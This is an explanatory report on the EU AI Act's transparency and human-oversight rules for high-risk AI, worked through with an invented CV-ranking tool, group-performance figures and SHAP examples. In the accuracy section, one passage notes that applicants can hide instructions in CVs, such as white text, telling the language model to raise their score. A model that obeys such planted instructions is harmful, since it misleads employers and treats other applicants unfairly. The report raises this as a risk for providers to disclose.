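# Transparency and human oversight of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act: what Articles 13, 14 and 16 require and where they fall short

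## The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and when they apply

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts begin to apply on different dates. The Act classifies AI systems by the risk their use creates and sets stricter rules for higher risk. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough, and to come with good enough instructions, for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Under Article 14, these systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

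The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the Act, and its *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. Companies may sell high-risk systems, the second level, only if they meet a set of requirements. The third level covers systems such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. All other systems can go on the market without any requirements. While preparing the proposal, the Commission estimated that this last group would make up 85% of AI systems.

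### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk category. The first covers AI in products already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, which include the law on medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 6* text, the system must be a safety component of such a product or the product itself. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the legal requirements before it goes on sale. The Commission's standard example is AI software in robot-assisted surgery.

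The second route depends only on how a system is used. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The listed uses include sorting CVs for recruiters, scoring exams and scoring the creditworthiness of loan applicants.

On either route, classification begins with the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* tells companies to establish that purpose, as specified by the provider, before turning to Article 6. The legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* (an unofficial annotated edition), covers what the provider states in the instructions for use, sales materials and technical documentation. A program that classifies text is therefore high-risk if its provider markets it for filtering job applications,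 but not simply because it classifies text.

An Annex III system can still escape the category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Article 6(3) gives four such cases:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
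- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider makes this judgement itself, but has to document it before marketing the system and has to register the system.

The exception does not cover systems on the Annex III list that profile people, which are always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's work performance, reliability, economic situation or similar traits. A program that ranks job applicants from their CVs would ordinarily do this. Its provider therefore cannot escape the high-risk category, or the duty to make human oversight possible, by arguing that the ranking is only preparatory and a recruiter makes the real decision.

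### Providers, deployers, overseers and affected persons

The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses the system under its own authority; private, non-professional use does not count. A software company that sells a CV-ranking program is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. One organisation can be both, as when a bank builds a credit-scoring system for its own use.

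Someone in the deployer's organisation has to watch the system. Article 14 refers to the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". This report calls them overseers, a term the Act does not define. In the recruitment example, the overseer is the recruiter who looks at the ranking and can depart from it. The job applicant is an affected person, meaning someone about whom a deployer makes a decision with the system's help. Applicants have no part in running the system, but they have some rights. EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the consolidated law, lists a right to complain to a market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) and a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on Annex III systems.

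### A product-safety law

The AI Act takes its structure from the EU's rules on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those rules, the legislator sets general safety requirements and the manufacturer shows that a product meets them before selling it. The CE marking shows buyers and inspectors that the manufacturer has done this, and a product that carries it can circulate throughout the EU. Improving the internal market is also one of the AI Act's stated aims, alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

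Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act (Articles 8 to 15) sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must design the system to meet these requirements, then put it through a conformity assessment, draw up a declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking before selling it or putting it into service.

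Who carries out the assessment depends on whether a system is high-risk under Annex I or Annex III. Most Annex I products go through their sector's existing procedure, which then also covers the Section 2 requirements. An outside body examining a surgical robot would therefore also examine its provisions for human oversight. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can involve an outside assessor. Providers of the others, such as CV-ranking programs and exam-scoring systems, assess their own products.

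The Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" and people to be able to oversee it "effectively", but it sets no number or test for either word. In EU product law, such detail comes from harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a provider that follows it has its product presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The standards for the AI Act are late, and the delay affects the whole timetable.

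This model suits properties that an assessor can measure on the product, such as the force with which a lift door closes. Human oversight fits it less easily because it happens after the sale, on the deployer's premises, and depends on staffing, workload and training that the provider does not control. Article 14 therefore makes oversight a property of the design, requiring that people be able to oversee the system effectively. Before the sale, an assessor can examine the interface and documentation, but not how carefully a recruiter will read the hundredth ranking of the week. The Act leaves the way people carry out oversight largely to separate duties on the deployer.

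### Which article does what

The opening sentences of Articles 13 and 14 set design requirements for high-risk AI without naming who must design the systems. The European Commission's *Article 13* states that "high-risk AI systems shall be designed and developed" so that deployers can interpret their output. The European Commission's *Article 14* uses the same construction to require that natural persons can oversee the systems.

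*Article 16*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the provider's duties in points (a) to (l). Point (a) requires providers to ensure that their high-risk systems comply with Section 2, which includes Articles 13 and 14. Other points cover quality management, records, conformity assessment, the CE marking, registration and corrective action. Point (k) requires providers to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The list does not mention human oversight by name.

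Article 14 contains the human oversight requirement, and Article 16(a) obliges the provider to meet it. A provider whose system fails Article 14 also breaches Article 16(a), which may be why people sometimes confuse the two. But Article 16 adds nothing about what good oversight consists of.

| Article | Subject | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Transparency of the system towards deployers; instructions for use | Provider, by way of Article 16(a) |
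| 14 | Human oversight: a design that lets people oversee the system effectively | Provider, by way of Article 16(a) |
| 16 | The provider's duties, including compliance with Articles 8 to 15 | Provider |
| 26 | The deployer's duties, including the choice of competent overseers | Deployer |
| 50 | Disclosure that someone is dealing with an AI system or with AI-generated content | Provider or deployer, depending on the case |

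Articles 13 and 50 both deal with transparency, but they cover different audiences and systems. Article 13 applies only to high-risk systems and covers the information that providers give deployers. Article 50, in a separate chapter, covers what members of the public are told, such as that they are talking to a chatbot or that a video is a deepfake. It applies whether or not the system is high-risk.

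Some systems fall under both Article 13 and Article 50. Suppose a chatbot interviews job applicants and scores their answers. Article 50 entitles the applicants to know that they are talking to a machine. Article 13 entitles the employer, but not the applicants, to instructions that explain, among other things, how accurate the scores are and what may distort them.

### When the rules apply

As of December 2026, Articles 13, 14, 16 and 26 are not yet binding. Under the original Act, they were to apply from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 to Annex I systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Annex III date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the Annex I date by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

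The preamble to the Omnibus gives the reasons. Standards, common specifications and other guidance were behind schedule, and member states were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules. The legislators argued that without this guidance and these authorities, companies would have faced much higher costs to comply with requirements whose practical meaning was unsettled. The argument has some force for Articles 13 and 14, since much of their content depends on how one reads words like "sufficiently" and "effectively".

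The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules apply after a transition period that would start once it confirmed that enough support was available, with maximum delays of sixteen and twelve months. The final law sets fixed dates instead. This gives companies certainty, but the dates no longer depend on whether the standards are ready. The preamble only urges the Commission to have supporting measures in place in time.

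Published accounts differ on when the EU adopted the Omnibus. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, took its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, the day it was signed, and that is the date to cite. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU separated the regulation from a larger package and fast-tracked it so that the new deadlines would take effect before the old one arrived. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

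The delay covers only part of the Act. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the general transparency obligations in Article 50 kept their date of 2 August 2026, and so already apply. Providers of systems that generate synthetic content and were on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to make the content detectable as AI-generated.

Nor did the Omnibus rewrite the two requirements. The Commission's online edition of the consolidated Act marks every passage that the Omnibus added or changed, and Articles 13 and 14 carry no such marks. The list of amendments passes over Articles 16 and 26 too. Some provisions around them did change:

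- **Safety components.** The Omnibus narrowed the definition that governs the Annex I route. Systems that serve only convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation no longer count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.
- **Overlap with sector law.** By 2 August 2027 the Commission has to adopt secondary legislation specifying where the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 may be limited for Annex I systems, because the product's own safety law gives equal or better protection. Articles 13 and 14 are within that range.
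- **Machinery.** AI in machinery moves out of the direct reach of the two articles. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- **AI literacy.** Article 4 used to oblige providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to support its development, with no guarantee of any particular level for any individual. This weakens a general rule that would have helped overseers, although the deployer's specific duties in Article 26 stand.

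Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply are also exempt under the amended Article 111, unless their design changes significantly after that date. According to the preamble, what matters is when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a CV-ranking program in November 2027, it can still sell the same program in 2029 without meeting Article 13 or Article 14, provided the design stays the same. Because providers update most software often, how long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

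## What the instructions for use must contain under Article 13

In the instructions for use, a provider tells deployers what a high-risk system does, how well it works and where it fails. Article 13(2) allows a digital or other suitable format. The information must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. Article 13(3) lists the minimum contents in points (a) to (f).

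Much of the same information goes into the technical documentation, which the provider prepares for authorities and outside assessors. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide from a German non-profit, the two documents are for different audiences. Before drafting the instructions, a provider has to consider how much its customers know about the technology.

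The table shows six entries from the instructions for an invented tool that ranks job applications. Each entry appears in a vague version and in a version that an employer could use. The tool uses a language model, which its provider rents from another company, to score each application from 0 to 100 and sort the applicants for each vacancy. All figures about the tool are invented.

| Entry | Vague version | Usable version (invented figures) |
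|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose, (b)(i) | "Helps HR teams find the best talent." | "Ranks written applications for office jobs in Germany, for a recruiter to review. Not for automatic rejections, promotions or management posts." |
| Accuracy, (b)(ii) | "The tool is 90% accurate." | "The provider tested the tool on 100 past vacancies with 50 applications each. Recruiters had judged 1,000 of the 5,000 applicants suitable. The tool placed 750 of them in the top ten for their vacancy and 250 lower down." |
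| Known failure conditions, (b)(ii) and (iii) | "Results depend on the quality of the input." | "The tool often misses work experience in scanned or two-column CVs. It also lowers the score for career breaks of over a year, which can disadvantage parents and people who have been ill." |
| Performance by group, (b)(v) | "The provider tests regularly for bias." | "Share of suitable applicants placed in the top ten: women 74%, men 76%; people with qualifications from outside the EU 58%, others 77%. The provider has no results for disability." |
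| Input data, (b)(vi) | "Accepts all common formats." | "CVs in German or English, up to five pages, as Word files or PDFs with selectable text. All test applications came from employers with more than 500 staff." |
| Oversight measures, (d) | "A human is always in the loop." | "Before the employer rejects anyone, a trained recruiter reads the top ten applications and ten chosen at random from the rest. The recruiter can move applicants or switch the ranking off." |

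### Contact details, purpose and accuracy

Point (a) requires the provider's identity and contact details, and those of its authorised representative (a company that acts for it in the EU) if it has one. An employer needs these when a score looks wrong. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), treats this point as a matter of customer support in its non-binding guide to Article 13. It recommends an online system where deployers file requests and the provider tracks them until they are resolved. In its example, officials who award aid to poor families open a request when their AI system proposes an unusual sum for one family. This is sensible, but a provider can satisfy the wording of point (a) by giving only its name and an email address.

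The intended purpose, in point (b)(i), determines which risks the provider has to describe, which groups of people matter and what counts as suitable input. The usable entry makes clear that an employer should not use this tool to rank applicants for a management post. Doing so would breach the employer's own duty under Article 26 to follow the instructions. The vague entry rules nothing out. A tool that "helps find talent" could also rank candidates for promotion, and the provider would then have to document the accuracy and risks of that use too, so the vague entry is less safe for the provider than it may look.

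Point (b)(ii) requires the provider to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which Article 15 covers, that it tested and that deployers can expect. Robustness means that a system keeps working despite errors or unusual input. The provider must also name the accuracy metric and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect these levels.

Article 13 obliges the provider to name its accuracy metric, but not to pick an informative one. Both accuracy entries in the table describe the same test. If the provider treats the top ten for each vacancy as the tool's list of suitable applicants, the tool was right about 750 suitable applicants inside the top ten and 3,750 unsuitable ones outside it. That makes 4,500 correct results out of 5,000, or 90%. But a program that labelled every applicant unsuitable would have scored 80%, since 4,000 of them were. The 90% figure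 also doesn't show what an employer most needs to know, which is that one suitable applicant in four landed outside the top ten.

This entry also covers security. Applicants can hide instructions in a CV, for instance in white letters on a white page, telling the language model to give a high score. The provider must warn the employer if it knows this sometimes works.

### Risks, groups and input data

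Point (b)(iii) requires the provider to describe known or foreseeable circumstances in which intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse of the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider can draw on the risk management that Article 9 requires. In recruitment, the dangers are mostly to rights. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists discrimination and the unfair exclusion of candidates among the risks of scoring applicants.

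This item covers risks that arise in intended use as well as misuse, although AESIA's explanation concentrates on preventing use for other purposes. The ranking tool gives low scores for career breaks when an employer uses it exactly as intended, so a list confined to misuse would omit this problem. The instructions should also warn against comparing the scores of people who applied for different vacancies, which is a foreseeable misuse. An employer given both warnings can have someone read the applications with career breaks and can keep each vacancy's scores separate.

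Under point (b)(v), the provider reports how the system performs for the specific people or groups it is meant to be used on. *TechOps*, a set of documentation templates for the AI Act (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), describes a real model that traces customers' outlines in photos so that an online shop can recommend clothing sizes. The model works well regardless of gender and skin tone, but measurably less well for some body shapes. Even for the shapes with the weakest results, its average error is smaller than a trained person's typical error when measuring a body. From this, a reader learns which group fares worse and whether the difference matters.

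They add that small errors can grow as they pass through the other parts of a system, so developers should also test the finished product. The same applies to the ranking tool, because the language model supplier's published figures would not show how the ranking treats applicants with foreign qualifications. The usable entry does show this, and an employer could respond by having a recruiter read all of those applicants' files. The line about disability is also useful because it keeps the employer from mistaking a missing test for a good result.

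As worded, the item on groups only requires disclosure, though AESIA reads it as a guarantee against unfair treatment. A provider could report the gap between 58% and 77%, change nothing and still comply with this item. But the gap might well put the provider or its customers in breach of other rules, such as anti-discrimination law.

Point (b)(vi) covers specifications for the input data "or any other relevant information" about the data used for training, validation and testing. The "or" leaves it unclear whether a provider must always supply both. For recruitment, Punzi and colleagues suggest listing the languages, scripts, layouts and document lengths the system can handle. An employer can check its applications against such a list. A firm with thirty staff would also learn from the usable entry that nobody has tested the tool on applications to companies of its size.

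### Explaining and interpreting the output

Two further items in point (b) cover different aspects of understanding individual results, though scholars disagree about how much explanation Article 13 requires. Under (iv), the provider describes what the system itself can do to explain its output. For the ranking tool, the provider might state that the screen highlights the three passages in a CV that most affected the score. Under (vii), the provider gives deployers the information they need to interpret the output and use it properly. For the same tool, it might state that the score does not predict job performance and that scores vary by up to three points when the tool processes the same CV twice.

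Without that second entry, a recruiter would naturally prefer an applicant with 81 points to one with 80, because the first ranks higher. But scores vary between runs, so the recruiter should treat the two as equal. Punzi and colleagues ask providers of recruitment tools how they inform deployers about candidates whose scores do not differ in a statistically significant way.

An explanation can also mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template, the explanation card, to prevent this and links it to items (iv) and (vii). The provider first analyses how far an explanation holds for similar cases, then writes down in plain language what a reader may conclude from it. In the paper's example, which uses old data, a bank's system refuses a loan and suggests that the applicant save 100 Deutschmarks.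 The provider adds on the card that this advice holds only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and that other changes, such as in the applicant's job, may alter the decision.

A similar note beside the highlighted CV passages could warn recruiters that an applicant might have ranked just as low without a given passage. Günther and colleagues leave it to future work to test with users whether the cards reduce misreadings. They also found that the cards become more technical for some kinds of explanation, which would make them harder for recruiters to follow.

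### Planned changes, oversight, upkeep and logs

Under point (c), the instructions must describe any changes to the system and its performance that the provider had already planned at the time of the initial conformity assessment. If the ranking tool's provider had planned to add support for French CVs, the instructions would have to state this and describe how the tool's performance would change, so that the employer knows when to expect different results.

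AESIA reads point (c) as covering changes more generally, because a system's performance can decline as the incoming data change, but the wording does not go that far. If the supplier of the language model replaces it with a new version that the ranking tool's provider had not planned for, point (c) does not cover the change. According to Punzi and colleagues, a new version of the underlying model may count as a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment. In any case, the old accuracy figures might no longer hold, and Article 13(2) requires the instructions to be correct.

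Under point (d), the instructions must describe the human oversight measures that Article 14 requires and the technical features that help deployers interpret the output. A bare statement that a human is in the loop is no use to an employer, which needs enough detail to work out, for example, that a recruiter has to read twenty applications for each vacancy, and to plan staff time accordingly.

The employer can also work out how much the measure achieves if the accuracy entry is specific enough, which the vague one is not. In the provider's test, an average of 2.5 suitable applicants per vacancy ended up among the 40 outside the top ten. A recruiter who reads ten of those 40 at random will on average see a quarter of these suitable applicants and miss the rest, even without making any mistakes. An employer that finds this unacceptable can have its recruiters read more.

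Point (e) covers the computing resources the system needs, its expected lifetime, and its maintenance, including how often the provider updates the software. The ranking tool's entry might state that it runs in a web browser, that the provider repeats the accuracy test every six months, and that employers should stop using it after three years. These details help an employer budget and judge whether anyone will notice if the tool gets worse.

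Finally, point (f) requires the instructions to describe, "where relevant", how deployers can collect, store and interpret the system's logs, the automatic records of events that Article 12 requires. If the ranking tool records each score, the version of the model and every change a recruiter makes to the order, an employer can count how often its recruiters depart from the ranking. The logs might show that a recruiter has approved 300 rankings without moving an applicant, which would give the employer reason to ask whether the recruiter agrees with the tool or has stopped reading.

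### Where the wording leaves the provider room

Only three of the seven items in point (b) apply to every high-risk system: its purpose, its accuracy and its risks. The provider must describe the system's ability to explain its output and give guidance on interpreting that output only "where applicable", and must describe the input data and report performance by group only "when appropriate". The Act defines neither phrase and does not require a provider that omits an item to explain why.

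This matters most for performance by group. It is hard to see how such results could be inappropriate for a tool that ranks people, but a provider might argue that it has nothing to report because it holds no data on applicants' health or ethnic origin. If it then omits the entry, an employer cannot tell whether the provider found no differences or never looked for any.

Punzi and colleagues address this by asking providers for reasons. A provider that leaves out the system's explanatory features has to say why they do not apply and what their absence means for human oversight. A provider that considers group results inappropriate has to say whether the instructions mention this. This goes further than the Act, but the provider only has to write a few more sentences.

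The condition on guidance for interpreting the output probably gives providers less freedom, because Article 13(1) requires without exception that deployers be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A provider that left out such guidance would have to achieve this through the system's design alone.

None of the items sets a minimum level of accuracy. Article 15 requires an appropriate level but gives no figure either. If the ranking tool had placed only 400 of the 1,000 suitable applicants in the top ten, instructions that accurately reported this would still satisfy Article 13. The disclosure might deter employers, but only if they see it before signing a contract, which Article 13 does not require. It requires only that the instructions accompany the system.

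Article 13 also does not require the provider to check whether deployers understand the instructions. The instructions must be comprehensible, but the provider does not have to show a draft to a recruiter and ask what the recruiter would do with scores of 81 and 80. Punzi and colleagues propose that providers collect deployers' comments on the instructions, survey deployers after they have begun using the system, or run experiments that vary how much information users see. This seems the easiest gap in Article 13(3) to close, since testing the instructions with a handful of recruiters for an afternoon would expose the worst misunderstandings.

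### Concise and complete at once

Article 13(2) requires the instructions to be both concise and complete. Article 13(3)(b) alone can require a lot of text. If the ranking tool's provider reported results for every combination of eight applicant groups, two languages and twelve job types, it would have 192 figures to print. Few recruiters would read them. But if it printed only the overall 75%, the figure that matters for a particular vacancy might be missing. Article 13(3) lists what the instructions must contain "at least", so a cautious provider has reason to add more.

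Providers are cautious partly for legal reasons. Lucaj and colleagues regard the list of suitable and unsuitable uses as fundamental to defining liability. A provider worried about lawsuits can protect itself with little effort by adding warnings, but each one makes the important warnings harder for the recruiter to find.

The usual recommendation is to present the information in layers. AESIA recommends explaining the system's overall logic first, then how it treats groups of similar cases, then each individual decision. Lucaj and colleagues recommend a format in which readers start with summaries and open the details they need. The appliedAI Institute separates stable information, such as the purpose and the provider's address, from information that depends on the current model, such as accuracy, so that a provider that changes its model knows which pages to rewrite.

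But the provider still chooses what goes on the first page of layered instructions, and it has a commercial interest in putting the more flattering figures there. The ranking tool's provider could easily leave the 58% for applicants with foreign qualifications to an appendix.

The instructions have more than one reader. The employer's IT department needs the technical specifications, the head of recruitment needs the accuracy figures, and the recruiter who oversees the tool needs to know when to distrust it. AESIA advises providers to adapt their language to each kind of user, and tells deployers to pass the information on to everyone in their organisation with some responsibility for the system. Otherwise, a recruiter may oversee the tool without having seen its instructions.

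AESIA advises holding back details that would confuse users, help attackers or reveal confidential data. For example, the instructions can warn recruiters about hidden text in CVs and show them how to spot it, without quoting the phrases that work best.

### Checklists and document templates

Several groups have tried to turn Article 13 into a template for providers or a checklist for assessors. AESIA's proposal is the simplest: a web page or similar document with the provider's contact details, the system's purpose, its recommended and discouraged uses, and information on performance, possible biases, possible attacks, data, logs and updates. This outline covers most of Article 13(3), but it has no heading for oversight measures or computing resources, so a provider using it would have to add both.

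*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) is written mainly for assessors. It translates the Act's requirements into checks, including eight for transparency. Two test the methods a system uses to explain its output. The other six verify that certain documents and notices exist: standard descriptions of the model and its data, a notice that users are dealing with AI, statements of limitations and risks, and plain-language explanations of technical terms. The notice belongs under Article 50 rather than Article 13. More importantly, an assessor could complete all eight checks without asking any deployer what the instructions mean.

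Lucaj and colleagues wrote three linked templates, for data, models and whole applications, and interviewed 15 people about them. Most were researchers or developers in industry. Their complaints suggest how hard the paperwork is in practice:

- Eight worried about having to enter the same information in several places, which makes documents hard to keep up to date.
- Seven found the full set overwhelming for someone who works on only one part of a system.
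- One objected that developers can hardly predict inappropriate uses, which Article 13 expects them to do where misuse is reasonably foreseeable.
- Two wanted to know how much they could leave out to protect their company's intellectual property.

Of the 15, only the two legal researchers knew what documentation the Act requires. In response, Lucaj and colleagues marked the fields that writers can copy from another template, added examples and made it possible to fill in parts of the templates automatically. They concede that documentation this thorough takes a lot of time and may be hard to sustain. The study is small, deals mostly with the broader technical documentation, and covers the people who write such documents, not the recruiters or doctors who would have to read the instructions.

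The most detailed attempt concerns recruitment. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to break Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's list of technical documentation into 94 requirements and 488 questions. Point (b) of Article 13(3) alone accounts for 24 of the questions. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested the questionnaire with users in a real recruitment system, and neither job applicants nor civil society organisations helped to write it. Its length also illustrates the problem that Lucaj and colleagues ran into, which is that a complete list may be too long for a small provider to work through.

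Punzi and colleagues deliberately chose the hardest case, a recruitment tool built on another company's general-purpose language model. The tool's provider is responsible for its compliance, including the instructions for use, but may lack the information it needs. The Act requires the model's supplier to give companies that build on the model only fairly general documentation. The fuller version, with details of the training process and the reasons for design choices, goes to the authorities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes a standard documentation form, but signing the code is voluntary, and Punzi and colleagues conclude that the form largely fails to provide the missing information. Suppliers can also invoke trade secrets.

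The gap would affect some entries for the invented ranking tool more than others. The provider can measure accuracy and group performance itself by running the tool on past applications with known outcomes. It can also vary details in test CVs, such as names or career breaks, and see how the scores change. It cannot describe training data it has never seen, so the most honest entry may be that the supplier has not disclosed the data. With an openly available model, the provider could examine more of the inner workings, for instance by analysing which CV features affect the score most, although Punzi and colleagues note that even open language models remain hard to interpret.

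The figures the provider does have may become outdated, because the supplier can change the model at any time. Article 25(4) addresses this by requiring the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A small software firm has little bargaining power against a large AI company, so standard terms would help. The Act encourages the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, to draft voluntary terms, but according to Punzi and colleagues it has not yet published any.

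## How much explanation Article 13 demands, and who receives it

The list in Article 13(3) is a minimum. Article 13(1) sets the general standard, which requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether a provider can meet this standard by describing its system well, or must also make it possible to find out why the system produced a particular output. On the second reading, a recruiter using the invented ranking tool would have to be able to learn why one applicant scored 43.

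### The standard of "sufficiently transparent"

In the European Commission's consolidated text, the second sentence of Article 13(1) requires a "type and degree" of transparency that enables providers and deployers to comply with their own duties under the Act. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), which discusses the Commission's draft, calls this "compliance-oriented" explainability. An employer must follow the ranking tool's instructions, monitor the tool and appoint competent overseers. The employer needs the information these tasks require, which is much less than the source code.

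The Act's preamble gives more detail in its recitals, numbered paragraphs that guide interpretation but are not binding. Under *Recital 72*, which responds to concerns about the "opacity and complexity of certain AI systems", deployers should be able to understand how a system works, evaluate it and know its strengths and limitations. This information should also help them choose the right system.

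According to the same recital, providers should consider the needs and foreseeable knowledge of their target deployers. What counts as "sufficient" therefore depends on the audience. A page of statistics that satisfies a bank's risk modellers may be useless to a recruiter in a small firm. The recital mentions measures that help deployers interpret outputs, but does not specify any.

The Act also uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, as Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues found in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025). They argue that this ambiguity creates a liability risk large enough to deter investment.

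### Must a provider explain individual outputs?

Much of the dispute is about what "interpret" means. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) distinguishes two senses of interpretability. The broad sense is understanding how a system works in general, while the narrow sense is understanding why it produced a particular output, for example which details of an application would have had to differ for the score to change.

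Some authors read the Act as requiring the narrow kind. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, argue that it implicitly requires explainable AI (XAI), techniques for making a model's results understandable. They describe three layers of explanation duties: the instructions for use, the technical documentation for authorities, and the explanations that deployers owe to affected persons. AESIA's non-binding guide recommends, under both points (b)(iv) and (b)(vii) of Article 13(3), that the output show the reason for a result and what changes would have led to a different one.

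The wording supports this side in several ways. Article 13(1) requires providers to design the system so that deployers can interpret "a system's output". If good documents were enough to meet that requirement, it would add little to Article 13(2), which already requires good instructions. Article 13(3)(b)(iv) covers the system's capabilities to provide information "relevant to explain its output", and point (d) covers technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) cites the mention of "interpretation tools and methods" in Article 14(4)(c) as a further reference to explainable AI.

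On the other reading, documentation and usable information are normally enough, and no particular technique is compulsory. Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) took this view of the Commission's draft in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) took it more cautiously in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They thought that Article 13 left open what interpretability requires technically, but did not read the draft as obliging providers to make every step of the data processing traceable. Schnurr, writing for the think tank CERRE, defends the documentation reading for the final Act. His project had support or input from CERRE members including Amazon and Microsoft.

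This side can also rely on points (b)(iv) and (vii), which both begin with "where applicable". Point (iv) requires the provider to describe whatever explanatory capabilities the system has, so the provider of a system without any would seem to have nothing to describe. Point (vii) concerns information in the instructions, which the provider writes before the system scores any applicant, so it can be general guidance, such as a warning that scores vary by up to three points. Schnurr adds that deployers receive only selected parts of the technical documentation, and that knowing how a system performs and where it fails can help people infer why it gave a certain result.

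The early papers deserve less weight than their number suggests, because they analysed the Commission's 2021 draft. The final text supports explanation more strongly, since it adds points (iv) and (vii) and the right to explanation in Article 86.

Article 13 does not mention contesting decisions, and the people who would want to contest them do not receive the information it requires. Some recent papers nonetheless overstate the article's requirements. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, claims that Article 13 requires explanations sufficient to understand and contest decisions.

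Article 13(1) is better read as requiring a result and leaving the method to the provider. An employer that knows the ranking tool marks applicants down for career breaks can have a recruiter read those applications, without an explanation for each score. But a loan officer using a credit score built from two hundred variables may be unable to tell whether a refusal rests on the applicant's debts or on an outdated address. General accuracy figures would then be little help in deciding whether to follow the score, and the provider would probably need to supply information about the individual output.

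*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) similarly argued that Article 13 of the draft required explanations of the system as a whole, while the oversight requirement might indirectly require explanations of single results. Schnurr also accepts explanations of single results where nothing else can mitigate a severe risk, and proposes that standards for each field identify those cases. As an alternative, he suggests showing how uncertain the system is about each output. For the ranking tool, this could be a range of scores beside each name.

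### What explanation techniques show

A provider that wants to explain individual outputs can build its system on a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree, or keep a complex model and explain its results with a separate technique (a post-hoc explanation). Schnurr expects simple models to be less accurate in general, especially with text and video, though he notes that some researchers dispute this. The ranking tool depends on a language model, so its provider would have to use post-hoc explanations or build a different product.

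Feature attribution is one common kind of post-hoc explanation. It assigns each factor a share of the result. The best-known method, SHAP, splits a prediction f(x) into the average prediction and one contribution Φ for each factor:

f(x) = average + Φ₁(x) + Φ₂(x) + … + Φd(x)

An example shows how this works and how it can mislead. Suppose a model predicts heart disease risk from only two factors, which divide patients into four groups of equal size.

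| Predicted risk | No chest pain on exercise | Chest pain on exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patient | 10% | 40% |
| Older patient | 50% | 32% |

A doctor wants to know why a model gives a younger patient with chest pain a score of 40% when the average is 33%. SHAP adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes each one makes. If age is added first, the score falls from 33% to 25%, a change of −8 points. If age is added after chest pain, the score rises from 36%, the average for patients with chest pain, to 40%, a change of +4. Age therefore receives −2, the average of the two changes. Chest pain receives +9 by the same method, so the patient's score is 33 − 2 + 9 = 40%.

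The arithmetic is exact, but the doctor could easily conclude from the −2 that this patient's youth lowers the predicted risk, and wrongly expect a higher risk for an older patient with the same symptom. The model gives that older patient 32%, because the effect of age depends on chest pain. Günther and colleagues show the same problem in real heart disease data, where SHAP values rise with age among similar patients but the prediction for one of those patients falls as age increases. Two of them had shown earlier that SHAP values behave as readers expect when a model is additive, meaning that each factor's effect does not depend on the others, but few complex models are additive.

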